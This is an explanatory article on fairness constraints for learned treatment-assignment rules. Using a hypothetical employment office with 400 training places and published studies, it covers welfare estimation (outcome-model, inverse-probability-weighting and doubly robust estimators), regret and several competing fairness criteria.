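# Fairness and equity constraints on learned treatment-assignment rules

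## What is a learned treatment-assignment rule?

A treatment-assignment rule is a function from a person's recorded characteristics to a treatment, or to a probability of treatment. The treatment can be a drug, a training course, a cash grant, or anything else that an institution can give to some people and not to others. An analyst learns such a rule by estimating it from data on people who received different treatments in the past, usually to get the best average outcome in a population. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists all study these rules, under names that include "policy", "statistical treatment rule" and "individualised treatment rule".

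A learned rule is designed to treat people differently, which raises questions of fairness. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) describes an employment office where women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses. A rule that maximises expected employment would then send every woman to vocational training and every man to a computer course. Whether that is objectionable depends partly on what the rule maximises and on how anyone can know what people gain.

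### An example: 400 training places

In a hypothetical example, an employment office has 1,000 job-seekers and 400 places on a training course. The job-seekers belong to two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or nationality, by which one compares the rule's effects. Within each group, the office can use its records to distinguish "high" types, who gain a lot from training, from "low" types, who gain less.

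| Group | Type | People | Gain in the probability of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 300 | 0.30 |
| A | low | 300 | 0.10 |
| B | high | 100 | 0.30 |
| B | low | 300 | 0.20 |

Without training, 50% of group A and 30% of group B find jobs. That makes 300 people in A and 120 in B, or 420 in all.

### Potential outcomes, gains and welfare

Training might help a particular job-seeker find work, make no difference, or even do harm by taking up weeks they could have spent applying for jobs. We can describe these possibilities by giving each person two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. Here each equals 1 if the person finds a job and 0 otherwise. We never observe both for the same person. If someone took the course, we don't see whether they would have found a job without it. This is the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and as Frauen, Melnychuk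 and Feuerriegel (2023) note in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, it means that an analyst cannot calculate the welfare of a new rule directly from the data.

What one can hope to estimate is an average. Write $X$ for the recorded characteristics. The gain (or treatment effect) for people with characteristics $x$ is

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,].$$

A gain of 0.30 means that training 100 such people produces 30 more jobs among them, but it does not show which people benefited. The gain would be the same if training helped 40 people get jobs and kept 10 others from getting jobs they would otherwise have found.

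Now let $\pi(x)$ be the probability with which a rule treats people with characteristics $x$. The welfare of the rule, which much of the literature calls its value, is the average outcome that it produces:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\,\pi(X)\,Y(1) + (1-\pi(X))\,Y(0)\,] = \mathbb{E}[Y(0)] + \mathbb{E}[\,\pi(X)\,\tau(X)\,].$$

The second form is easier to use because the baseline $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ is the same under every rule (0.42 in the example), so we can compare rules by adding up the gains of the people each one treats. The average gain over all 1,000 job-seekers is 0.21, so a lottery for the 400 places, which serves as a benchmark for other rules, would produce 84 extra jobs on average.

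Welfare in this sense includes only what the outcome $Y$ measures. Tetenov's (2017) lecture slides, *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, list adjustments a decision-maker may want to make to $Y$ beforehand, such as subtracting the cost of treatment or giving some people more weight than others. Without such adjustments, a job adds the same amount to welfare whoever gets it.

### What the data have to contain

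The data come from a past decision rule, which is how caseworkers, doctors or experimenters assigned treatments. Two conditions must hold for the analyst to learn about a new rule from the old one's results.

The first condition is unconfoundedness, which means that the recorded characteristics account for everything that influenced both past treatment and outcome. Among people with identical records, treatment must have been as good as randomly assigned. If caseworkers picked the most motivated applicants and nobody recorded motivation, a comparison of trained and untrained people would attribute the effect of motivation to the course. The second condition is overlap, which means that every kind of person had some chance of each treatment, so the past probability of treatment, the propensity $e(x)$, lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the office had never trained a low type from group B, its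 files would contain no evidence of what training does for such people.

A randomised experiment ensures both overlap and unconfoundedness by design. With administrative records, analysts can check overlap, but they must judge whether unconfoundedness holds based on how the past decisions were made.

Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, show how much adjusting for differences between treated and untreated people can matter, in a rare case with a known answer. California's GAIN programme, which began in 1986, offered welfare recipients education and help with job search. An experiment randomised entry separately in each county, with treatment probabilities from 0.50 to 0.86. Athey and Wager pooled 19,170 people from four counties. Because incomes also differed by county, the pooled data were no longer a clean experiment. Treated people earned 208 dollars a quarter more than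 untreated people, but using the true county probabilities reduced the difference to 146 dollars. An estimate that ignored the counties and adjusted only for recorded personal characteristics came to 141 dollars, which is well within the standard error of about 27 dollars, so the adjustment removed nearly all of the distortion. It worked because the records were good, covering 28 characteristics, including ten quarters of past earnings.

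The set-up also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. If a trained job-seeker fills a vacancy that an untrained one would have got, the true gain in jobs is smaller than the sum of the individual gains.

### Three ways to estimate a rule's welfare

Suppose the conditions hold and we want to evaluate a candidate rule $\pi$. For each of $n$ people, the data include the characteristics $X_i$, the treatment received $T_i$ (1 or 0) and the outcome $Y_i$. Frauen and colleagues present the three standard estimators.

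An *outcome model* predicts the result of each treatment for each kind of person. Write $\hat\mu_1(x)$ and $\hat\mu_0(x)$ for the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. Then average the predictions that correspond to the rule:

$$\hat V_{\text{OM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\pi(X_i)\,\hat\mu_1(X_i) + (1-\pi(X_i))\,\hat\mu_0(X_i)\big].$$

This is as good as the model. If the predictions are off for some kind of person, so is the estimate.

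*Inverse-probability weighting* does without predicted outcomes. It uses the outcomes that people actually had and reweights them, so that the sample looks as if the new rule had generated it:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\, Y_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{T_i\,\pi(X_i) + (1-T_i)(1-\pi(X_i))}{T_i\,e(X_i) + (1-T_i)(1-e(X_i))}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the new rule gives person $i$ the treatment they actually received, and the denominator is the chance that the past rule did so. If the new rule trains everyone, a trained person whose past chance of training was 0.25 counts four times, representing themselves and three similar people who were not trained. When overlap is thin, the estimate depends heavily on a few individuals, since a trained person whose past chance was 0.02 counts fifty times.

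The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{OM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{T_i}(X_i)\big).$$

A small calculation shows why the estimator is called doubly robust. Suppose that people of some kind find work with probability 0.8 if trained, that a quarter of them were trained in the past, and that the outcome model wrongly predicts 0.9. For a rule that trains all of them, the outcome model alone gives 0.9. The correction adds, on average, $0.25 \times 4 \times (0.8 - 0.9) = -0.1$, which brings the estimate to the correct 0.8. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors average to zero, so the correction does too, even with the wrong weights. The estimator is therefore right on average if either the outcome model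 or the propensities are right, but there is no such guarantee if both are wrong.

### Choosing from a limited class of rules

An analyst who knew $\tau(x)$ exactly could simply treat everyone with a positive gain or, if places were short, fill them in order of gain. With a finite sample, the analyst has only noisy estimates, and a search over all conceivable rules will find one that fits the noise. Tetenov cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye showing that if a characteristic varies continuously and every rule is allowed, then without further assumptions the worst-case loss does not shrink at all as the sample grows, because no two people share exactly the same value.

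So the analyst fixes a class $\Pi$ of permitted rules in advance and picks the one with the highest estimated welfare:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \hat V(\pi).$$

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call this empirical welfare maximisation. There are also practical reasons to limit the class. Law or ethics may exclude some rules, officials may want a simple eligibility score, and a budget may cap the number of places. Fairness requirements can also shrink $\Pi$, for instance by excluding rules under which the share of people treated varies with race.

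A linear rule treats people whose weighted sum of characteristics exceeds a cut-off. A quadrant rule sets one threshold for each of two characteristics. Tetenov's slides compare such rules on data from the National Job Training Partnership Act study, an experiment with 11,204 adult applicants in the United States. The rules use only years of education and earlier earnings, and the outcome is earnings over the following 30 months. Training everyone would raise earnings by 1,157 dollars per applicant, or 383 dollars after subtracting the average cost of 774 dollars.

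| Rule | Share treated (ignoring cost) | Gain in dollars | Share treated (net of cost) | Net gain in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit linear regressions, treat if predicted gain is positive | 100% | 1,157 | 96% | 466 |
| Best linear rule | 90% | 1,408 | 90% | 712 |
| Best quadrant rule | 93% | 1,277 | 83% | 687 |
| Fit flexible curves, treat if predicted gain is positive | 82% | 1,867 | 69% | 1,257 |

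The flexible rule looks far better, but its estimate needs the largest discount because the rule has the most freedom to fit chance patterns in the sample. The sample of 11,000 people is large enough to show that training works on average, but barely large enough to show who should get it. Even the linear rule's net gain has a 95% confidence interval from −$107 to $1,532.

Shallow decision trees are another popular class. A tree of depth 2 asks at most two yes-or-no questions about each person before assigning a treatment. To fit one to the GAIN data, Athey and Wager computed a doubly robust score for each person's gain,

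$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{T_i - \hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{T_i}(X_i)\big),$$

less a cost of treatment, and searched for the tree that maximises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (2\pi(X_i)-1)\hat\Gamma_i$. A person's score enters with a plus sign if the tree treats that person and with a minus sign if it does not. The search is mathematically the same as a classification problem in which the sign of the score is the label and its size is the weight, so existing software can do the work. Race and gender went into the estimates of $\hat\mu$ and $\hat e$, where they helped to correct for confounding, and stayed out of the tree, because the law does not allow their use in allocating treatment.

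The depth-2 tree scored 0.098 on their measure of improvement over random assignment, compared with 0.095 for an unrestricted rule built from a large ensemble of trees (standard errors 0.026). They detected no loss from restricting the tree to two questions. The depth-1 tree did worse, at 0.065, and was unstable enough to change who would be treated. When they refitted it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, six of the trees treated high-school graduates and the other four treated people with children.

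### Regret

Regret is the shortfall of the learned rule against the best rule in the permitted class:

$$R(\hat\pi) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi).$$

Suppose that the employment office draws the wrong conclusion about group B from a small sample and trains 100 low types there instead of the 100 high types. Each of those places yields 0.20 of a job instead of 0.30, so the office loses 10 jobs, a regret of 0.01 per job-seeker. Regret is measured against the best permitted rule, so if the law permitted only a lottery, the lottery's 84 jobs would be the best attainable result and its regret would be zero. Regret therefore captures what the analyst loses by not knowing enough, but excludes what society loses by forbidding better rules. When the prohibition is a fairness constraint, that second loss is usually called the price of fairness.

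Much of the theory since 2004 consists of guarantees about regret. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, considered a planner who has data from a randomised experiment and must decide how many characteristics to use. With perfect knowledge, using more characteristics is always better, but with a sample, finer distinctions leave fewer people in each cell. Manski derived a bound on the largest possible regret relative to the best rule using every characteristic, and from it, sample sizes beyond which using more characteristics is sure to help.

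Kitagawa and Tetenov changed the benchmark to the best rule within the permitted class. They showed that, when the propensities are known, worst-case regret is at most

$$C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $M$ is the range of the outcome and $\kappa$ is the smallest chance that anyone had of either treatment. The number $v$, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of the class: it is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For linear rules in $d$ characteristics it is $d+1$. Quadrupling the sample halves the bound, and thin overlap (small $\kappa$) inflates it. They also proved that no other method can achieve a faster rate across all the situations their assumptions allow.

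In practice, propensities are known when the data come from an experiment. Athey and Wager (2021) used doubly robust scores to obtain the same $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate for observational data with unknown propensities. Their guarantee holds only in large samples, and only if the estimates of outcomes and propensities improve quickly enough as data accumulate.

In the survey *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) judges that the field has "arguably achieved theoretical maturity". Most of the recent work it covers relaxes one assumption at a time, to allow for cases where people affect one another's outcomes, the target population differs from the sample, the complexity of the class of rules is chosen from the data, or the budget is uncertain. Some of it changes the objective to account for inequality or protected groups.

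Opocher also learns a quadrant rule from an experiment in Amravati, India, that gave cash grants of 6,000 rupees to a random third of 1,345 small entrepreneurs. The rule gives the grant to people older than 29.5 years whom their peers rank above the 71st percentile. On held-out data, profits, the outcome measure, averaged 4,197 rupees with no grants, 5,218 under the rule and 5,490 with grants for all. The rule cost a quarter as much as grants for all. Opocher concludes that targeting preserves most of the gain. That may be true, but the interval for the difference between targeting and universal grants runs from minus 1,240 to plus 697 rupees, so targeting could also lose much of the gain. The rule also excludes everyone in their twenties, and Opocher warns that targeting by community rankings could be unattractive if it systematically disadvantages poorer or younger entrepreneurs, or protected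 groups.

### Assigning is different from forecasting

Most research on fair algorithms has dealt with prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. Forecasts are meant to match outcomes, so once the outcomes are known, researchers can count the errors and compare them across groups. An assignment rule, by contrast, changes outcomes through the treatments it assigns. The data do not record the correct treatment for each person, because identifying it would require both potential outcomes, so criteria based on error rates do not carry over directly. Bearth and colleagues similarly distinguish standard classification, which aims to replicate historical patterns, from learned rules, which prescribe treatments to optimise an objective.

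People at high risk of a bad outcome are not necessarily the ones whom treatment helps most, so a rule that ranks people by predicted risk can prioritize the wrong people. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) tested this in a field experiment that reminded students to renew their financial aid. Sending reminders first to the students least likely to file achieved "exactly the opposite of the desired effect" and did significantly worse than prioritizing students by estimated gains.

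*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) covers five datasets and finds that the relation between risk and gain varies by domain. When the only goal was the largest total benefit, targeting by gain did at least as well as targeting by risk in all five, even when fairly severe confounding biased the estimates. The advantage narrowed when the measure of welfare gave more weight to people at higher risk. Targeting by risk thus reflects partly a mistake about who benefits and partly a view that benefits to higher-risk people count more.

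In the employment office, group membership is the only recorded predictor of who will stay jobless without training. Targeting by risk would therefore give all 400 places to group B, where 70% would stay jobless without training. That would create 90 extra jobs, only slightly more than the lottery would.

### The best unconstrained rule

In the example, there are 400 places and exactly 400 high types, each with a gain of 0.30. The only rule that maximises total welfare trains all the high types and nobody else. It produces 120 extra jobs and raises the overall job rate from 42% to 54%.

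| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share trained | 50% | 25% |
| Extra jobs | 90 | 30 |
| Extra jobs per 100 people | 15 | 7.5 |
| Job rate without training | 50% | 30% |
| Job rate under the rule | 65% | 37.5% |

Both groups are better off than without the programme. But members of group B are half as likely to get a place and gain half as much per head, and the gap in job rates widens from 20 to 27.5 percentage points. The example takes every gain as known, so these differences don't come from bad data or a mistaken estimate, and the rule uses only a person's type, not their group. If the result is nonetheless unfair to group B, should a fair rule remove the difference in places, in gains or in final job rates?

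## What could a fair rule equalise?

The employment office could equalise the share of each group that it trains, each group's average gain from training, or the share of each group that ends up in work. The table shows the rule that creates the most jobs under each requirement. Some figures include half-jobs because they are averages.

| What the rule equalises | Places for A | Places for B | Extra jobs | Job rate in A | Job rate in B |
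|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best unconstrained rule) | 300 | 100 | 120 | 65% | 37.5% |
| Treatment rates | 240 | 160 | 114 | 62% | 40.5% |
| Average gains | 225 | 175 | 112.5 | 61.25% | 41.25% |
| Final job rates | 25 | 375 | 92.5 | 51.25% | 51.25% |

Write $S$ for the protected attribute and $\pi(x,s)$ for the probability with which a rule treats someone in group $s$ with characteristics $x$. The welfare of group $s$ is then

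$$V_s(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid S=s] + \mathbb{E}[\pi(X,s)\,\tau(X,s)\mid S=s].$$

The first term, the job rate without training, is 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B. The second is the group's average gain, which depends on who gets the places.

### Equal treatment rates

Action fairness means treatment is statistically independent of the protected attribute, so $\mathbb{E}[\pi(X,S)\mid S=s]$ is the same for every group. With 400 places for 1,000 people, the office must train 40% of each group. In A it trains 240 high types, which yields 72 jobs. In B it trains all 100 high types and 60 low types, which yields 42 jobs. The total is 6 jobs lower than under the unconstrained rule because 60 places have moved from people with a gain of 0.30 to people with a gain of 0.20.

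The office has filled each group's places in order of gain, which amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that decision-makers who differ only in how much they value diversity could all agree to improve on any rule without group-specific cut-offs.

Bearth and colleagues choose action fairness for their work on Swiss labour-market programmes. They argue that it suits a decision-maker who wants to give every group the same opportunity to get a beneficial treatment, and that the law often requires something similar. It is also the easiest notion to verify, since anyone with a list of who was treated can check it by counting. The office has less direct control over outcomes, which depend on whether people turn up and what they do afterwards.

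The same paper gives the standard objection to action fairness. Suppose one programme is a course in the local language and the protected attribute is citizenship. Equal shares would put native speakers into classes that teach them nothing and prolong their unemployment. Action fairness makes most sense when the treatment helps every group, even if it helps some more than others.

Frauen and colleagues give a toy example in which the harm is worse. A student loan raises the later salaries of men with high grades and lowers those of women with high grades. The rule cannot use gender, so a lender must treat both groups alike. Because the men outnumber the women four to one, the rule with the highest total welfare lends to both groups and lowers the women's salaries.

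### Equal treatment of people with the same record

One reply to the language-course objection is to compare only people who have the same command of the language. More generally, a decision-maker can draw up a list of permitted characteristics $x$ and require that

$$\pi(x,s) = \pi(x,s') \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and any two groups } s, s'.$$

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with university admissions, where applicants with the same test score must have the same chance of a place, whatever their gender. This is appealing because nobody can point to a person from the other group with an identical record who was treated better.

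If a job-seeker's type is the permitted characteristic, the unconstrained rule already passes, since it trains every high type and no low type. It still trains half of group A and a quarter of group B, because the groups contain different shares of high types. The formula's effect depends on which characteristics the office permits. If the office also permitted home district, and the two groups lived in different districts, a rule could train nobody in group B and still satisfy the formula. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, warn that when a permitted characteristic is a good proxy for the protected attribute, conditioning on it can lead to discrimination against the group that needed protection.

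Treating people with equal records equally also leaves their outcomes unequal when they face different obstacles later. A training programme may admit people even-handedly, but some of them may lack transport or have children to look after. In data from an entrepreneurship training programme, Bian and colleagues found that members of one demographic group were almost 20% less likely to get an internship than members of another. They therefore define a companion notion of fairness, which requires people with the same $x$ to have the same expected outcome in every group. Our unconstrained rule fails this requirement because a trained high type finds work with probability 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

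A decision-maker who finds the list of permitted characteristics arbitrary can replace it with the gain itself. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, call the result benefit fairness:

$$P(T=1 \mid \tau=\delta, S=s) = P(T=1 \mid \tau=\delta, S=s') \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

Plecko and Bareinboim's procedure ranks people by expected gain and treats them in that order until the budget runs out. If several people tie at the cut-off, a lottery with the same odds in each group decides among them. They prove that no rule within the budget produces more welfare, so benefit fairness can be achieved without losing any. But the criterion is so weak that the unconstrained rule in the employment office satisfies it, with all the disparities that prompted the search for a fairness criterion. Plecko and Bareinboim describe it as a minimal requirement.

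### Equal gains

Perhaps the office should require equal gains, meaning that the programme's average gain per group member, $\mathbb{E}[\pi(X,s)\,\tau(X,s)\mid S=s]$, is the same for every $s$. In the example, training 225 high types in A yields 67.5 jobs, or 11.25 per 100 members of the group. Training 100 high types and 75 low types in B yields 45 jobs, which is also 11.25 per 100. Both job rates rise by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 20 points, as it would without training.

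The rationale is that a public programme should benefit each group equally but should not be responsible for inequalities it did not create. People who accept this can still disagree about whether the office should equalise the absolute rise in the job rate or the rise relative to its starting level. The relative rise is 37.5% in B but only 22.5% in A.

There is another complication, which Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, work out. One can measure how far a group has come from its worst option, or how far it still is from its best one. If the office could train everybody, the average gain would be 0.20 in A and 0.225 in B. Under the equal-gains rule, A therefore falls 0.0875 short of what training could do for it, and B falls 0.1125 short. A spokesman for group B could fairly complain. The conflict is a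 matter of arithmetic, since for any rule

$$(\text{gain}_B - \text{gain}_A) + (\text{shortfall}_B - \text{shortfall}_A) = \text{possible gain}_B - \text{possible gain}_A,$$

and both differences on the left can be zero only if the right-hand side is zero.

Mashiat and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice, using estimates for 3,375 households that received homeless services in one metropolitan area between 2007 and 2014. The outcome was the probability of not needing the services again within two years. The gap in this probability between a household's best and worst service averaged 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for those with children. As a result, the two measures differed on which group the actual allocation had favoured.

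Equalising average gains across groups can also mean treating people differently even when they would gain equally. To equalise gains, the office turns away 75 high types in A and trains 75 low types in B. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes a compromise. It compares every pair of people from different groups and penalises any difference in their chances of treatment, with a heavier penalty when their gains are closer. A decision-maker can then weigh this penalty against the gap in average gains.

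### Equal final outcomes and max-min fairness

A rule equalises final outcomes when $V_s(\pi)$ itself is the same for every group. Frauen and colleagues use a version with a tolerance, $|V_s(\pi) - V_{s'}(\pi)| \le \alpha$, which they call envy-free fairness. Group B starts 20 points behind, so its average gain has to be 20 points larger than A's. To achieve this, the office must give B 375 of the 400 places. B then gets 85 extra jobs and A gets 7.5, and both groups reach a job rate of 51.25%.

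This is the only rule in the table that removes the gap in job rates, which is the inequality people live with. It turns away 275 high types in group A to make room for 275 low types in group B, and it relies on one training course to compensate for everything that caused the original gap. Bringing group B up to 50% also takes at least 350 places. With fewer, no rule can equalise the job rates.

Max-min fairness avoids the problem of impossibility. It selects the rule that does the most for whichever group ends up worse off:

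$$\pi^{\text{mm}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_s V_s(\pi).$$

With 300 places, the max-min rule would give all of them to group B, raising its job rate to 47.5%, still below A's 50%. With 400 places, it gives the same allocation as equalising final outcomes. If the two job rates differed, the office could raise the lower one by moving a place from the better-off group to the worse-off group, so the allocation would not maximise the lower rate.

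Frauen and colleagues prove a related result for rules that satisfy action fairness. If the max-min rule leaves room to help the worse-off of two groups by treating some people slightly more or less often, it must equalise the groups' outcomes. When there is no such room, the max-min rule can leave outcomes unequal. In a second loan example from the paper, lending helps everyone but helps men with high grades most. The max-min rule lends to everyone, whereas equalising outcomes would mean withholding loans from people who would benefit from them.

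The idea behind max-min fairness goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. Critics usually object that it gives the worse-off group absolute priority. Even if the low types in B gained only 0.01 from training, the max-min rule would still give all 400 places to B. Compared with the unconstrained rule, this would raise B's job rate from 37.5% to 38.25% and cut the total number of extra jobs from 120 to 33.

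Frauen and colleagues prove that if every rule is allowed, including rules that use the protected attribute, then some rule that maximises total welfare also satisfies max-min fairness. One such rule treats each person according to the rule that is best for their group. No other rule gives any group more, so none can give the worse-off group more or produce a higher average over the whole population.

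With 1,000 places, the employment office could train everybody, which is the best rule for each group because every gain is positive. The job rates would be 70% for A and 52.5% for B, and no other rule would raise either. The office could narrow the remaining gap of 17.5 points only by taking places from A, which would not help B.

With 400 places, the best rule for A uses all 400, and so does the best rule for B, so the office cannot combine them. The rule that maximises the total leaves B at 37.5%, although B could reach 51.25%. The groups' best rules also conflict when a rule may not distinguish between the groups, as with the lender who had to treat men and women with high grades alike. The max-min rule there lends to one in three applicants with high grades.

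### Equal treatment among those who would benefit

Equal treatment rates ignore whether people need the treatment. Imai and Jiang propose to compare only people whom the decision would affect in the same way. They sort people by both potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, into groups that statisticians call principal strata, and they require that within each stratum the protected attribute makes no difference:

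$$P(T=1 \mid Y(1), Y(0), S) = P(T=1 \mid Y(1), Y(0)).$$

Imai and Jiang sort people into strata by what their outcomes would be with and without treatment. Principal fairness, as they call it, requires the treatment rate within each stratum to be the same for every group. In their example, a judge decides whether to detain arrestees before trial, and the outcome is whether an arrestee commits a new crime. Some would do so only if released, some in either case, some in neither, and a few only if detained. In their hypothetical figures, the judge detains 80% of those who would offend in either case and 20% of those who would offend in neither, whichever racial group they belong to. The rates in the other two strata are also the same for both groups. The judge still detains 50% of one group and 44% of the other, because the first contains more people who would offend in either case. Imai and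 Jiang regard these decisions as fair. If every stratum made up the same share of each group, principal fairness would imply equal overall treatment rates.

For the employment office, the relevant stratum is people who would find a job only with training. If training never prevents anyone from finding a job, a gain of 0.30 among 300 people means that training would help 90 of them. In total, it would help 120 people in A and 90 in B. The unconstrained rule reaches 75% of these people in A and 33% in B. To equalise the two rates, the office would give about 212 places to A and 188 to B, which would yield 111 jobs. Full principal fairness would also require the rates to match among people who would find work anyway and among those who would stay jobless regardless.

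*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) measures departures from the definition by the largest gap between groups within a stratum. Researchers can then test whether showing judges a risk score narrows that gap. Estimating the gap requires an assumption, such as "training never leaves anyone without a job they would otherwise have had", because nobody observes both potential outcomes for the same person.

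Plecko and Bareinboim argue that principal fairness can mislead even when the estimates are right. In their hypothetical hospital, clinicians know each cancer patient's sex and severity of illness, $w$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by $w/3$ for both sexes, and the clinicians operate on everyone whose severity is above 0.5. This rule seems fair, since patients with the same severity get the same treatment and have the same expected gain. But more of the men are severely ill, so among the patients whom surgery would save, 7/8 of the men get it and only half of the women, which violates principal fairness.

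An oracle that knew which patients surgery would save could divide the operations equally between the sexes. The clinicians see only severity, and to equalise the rates at which men and women who would be saved get surgery, they would have to pass over some patients in favour of others who are expected to benefit less. Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness should depend on what the decision-maker can know. Their conclusion is persuasive as a defence of the clinicians, who have done nothing wrong, but less so as a description of the result, because a woman whom surgery would have saved had a worse chance of getting it than such a man.

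### Counterfactual fairness

None of the notions so far asks *why* the groups differ. Counterfactual fairness does. A rule satisfies it if each person would have had the same chance of treatment had they belonged to the other group, with everything that follows from group membership changed accordingly. Let $X(s')$ be the characteristics that a person from group $s$ would have had in group $s'$. Then

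$$\pi(X(s), s) = \pi(X(s'), s').$$

Bian and colleagues describe an applicant, Nancy, who has a test score of 59. Had she been a man, the effects of gender on her life would have given her a score of 50. A counterfactually fair university must give Nancy with 59 the same chance of admission as her male counterpart with 50. A rule that gives equal scores equal chances would violate this. A version for outcomes requires Nancy's probability of graduating with honours to be the same as her male counterpart's. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) relaxes the outcome version by requiring only that the advantage a person gains from the protected attribute stay below some $\epsilon$.

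A rule can treat two groups at equal rates without being counterfactually fair. Imai and Jiang construct a case with a score between 0 and 1, where people in group 1 tend to score higher than people in group 0. A rule that treats members of group 1 if they score at least 0.8, and members of group 0 if they score at least 0.4, treats 36% of each group. Group membership does not cause the difference in scores, so a person with a score of 0.6 who switched from group 0 to group 1 would keep that score but lose the treatment. A single cut-off of 0.4 would be counterfactually fair, but it would treat 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0.

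To apply the criterion, we need to know which characteristics the protected attribute influences and by how much. The employment office's table doesn't contain this information. It shows that high types make up half of group A and a quarter of group B, but these figures fit more than one explanation. If discrimination at school caused the difference, then some of the low types in B would have been high types had they belonged to A, and the unconstrained rule is counterfactually unfair to them. If members of B just happen to be older, and age reduces the gain from training, the same rule may be fair.

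Some statisticians doubt that the question makes sense, because it is hard to say what it would mean to change someone's race while holding the person fixed. Imai and Jiang recall the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Principal fairness avoids this difficulty because it considers the effects of the decision rather than the effects of race or sex.

### Blocking only the illegitimate influences

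Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the protected attribute on the decision, including influences that many people would accept. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, forbid only selected influences. In their example, staff at a child-abuse hotline decide for each call whether to send a caseworker. Race should have no direct effect on the decision, but an indirect effect through recorded facts that predict abuse may be acceptable. The causal diagram then contains a forbidden path from race straight to the decision and a permitted path through the recorded facts, which are called mediators.

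The strength of the forbidden path is a path-specific effect. Let $M(s')$ be the mediators that a family would have in group $s'$. The effect compares the decision the family would get if staff saw group $s$ but the mediators stayed as they would be in group $s'$ with the decision it would get if both belonged to $s'$:

$$\text{PSE} = \mathbb{E}[T(s, M(s'))] - \mathbb{E}[T(s')].$$

Suppose that 20% of families in group A and 30% in group B have a record of neglect. Staff visit 60% of A families with a record and 20% of those without one, and both rates are 10 percentage points higher for B families. Overall, staff visit 28% of A families and 42% of B families. The direct path accounts for 10 points of this 14-point difference, and the difference in records accounts for the other 4. A constraint on the direct path would therefore reduce the difference to 4 points.

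Nabi and colleagues constrain effects on outcomes as well as on decisions. In the hotline example, they suggest that race should not affect whether a child is separated from its family, either directly or through the hotline's decisions. To learn a rule, they construct a "fair world", the probability distribution that is closest to the real data while keeping the forbidden effects at zero (or within a chosen tolerance). They then look for the best rule in that world. New calls still come from the real world, so the rule cannot use a family's recorded race and mediators directly. It has to average over them or replace them with values drawn from the fair world, which discards information.

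This loss appeared in their simulations, where the average outcome with one learning method was 7.2 without the constraints and 6.1 with them, still above the 4.8 produced by past decisions. They also used data on 5,278 American defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The data contain no measure of social benefit, so Nabi and colleagues invented one, with a parameter for how bad it is to release someone who reoffends. For most values of the parameter, the constrained rule narrowed the racial gap in detention without closing it. Part of the gap remained because they had allowed race to influence detention through prior convictions.

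Nabi and colleagues leave it to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public to decide which paths are legitimate. In the cancer example, the women are less severely ill because regular screening catches their tumours earlier. Plecko and Bareinboim let the clinicians judge this path unfair and recalculate each woman's gain as if she had been diagnosed as late as a man. If the hospital can operate on half of its patients, it would now treat women with a severity above about 0.29 and men above about 0.71. A woman at 0.3 would get an operation that improves her chance of survival by 10 percentage points, while a man at 0.7 would miss one worth 23 points. Women and men would get equal numbers of operations, but it is hard to see this as correcting an injustice.

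Path-specific notions also require more knowledge than the others here. The analyst must have the right causal diagram, with correctly placed mediators, and must be able to estimate how the protected attribute changes them. Unrecorded causes that mediators share with decisions or outcomes can invalidate the estimates. $T(s, M(s'))$ combines values from two situations that never occur together, and Imai and Jiang point out that it rests on an assumption that may fail even if an experimenter could randomise the mediators. Frauen and colleagues object that analysts rarely know the exact causal structure. Bearth and colleagues avoid causal notions for the same reason and accept that they can then address only the visible part of unfairness, not its causes. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) instead studies only how far the available actions can reduce disparities in outcomes.

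### Who would choose which notion?

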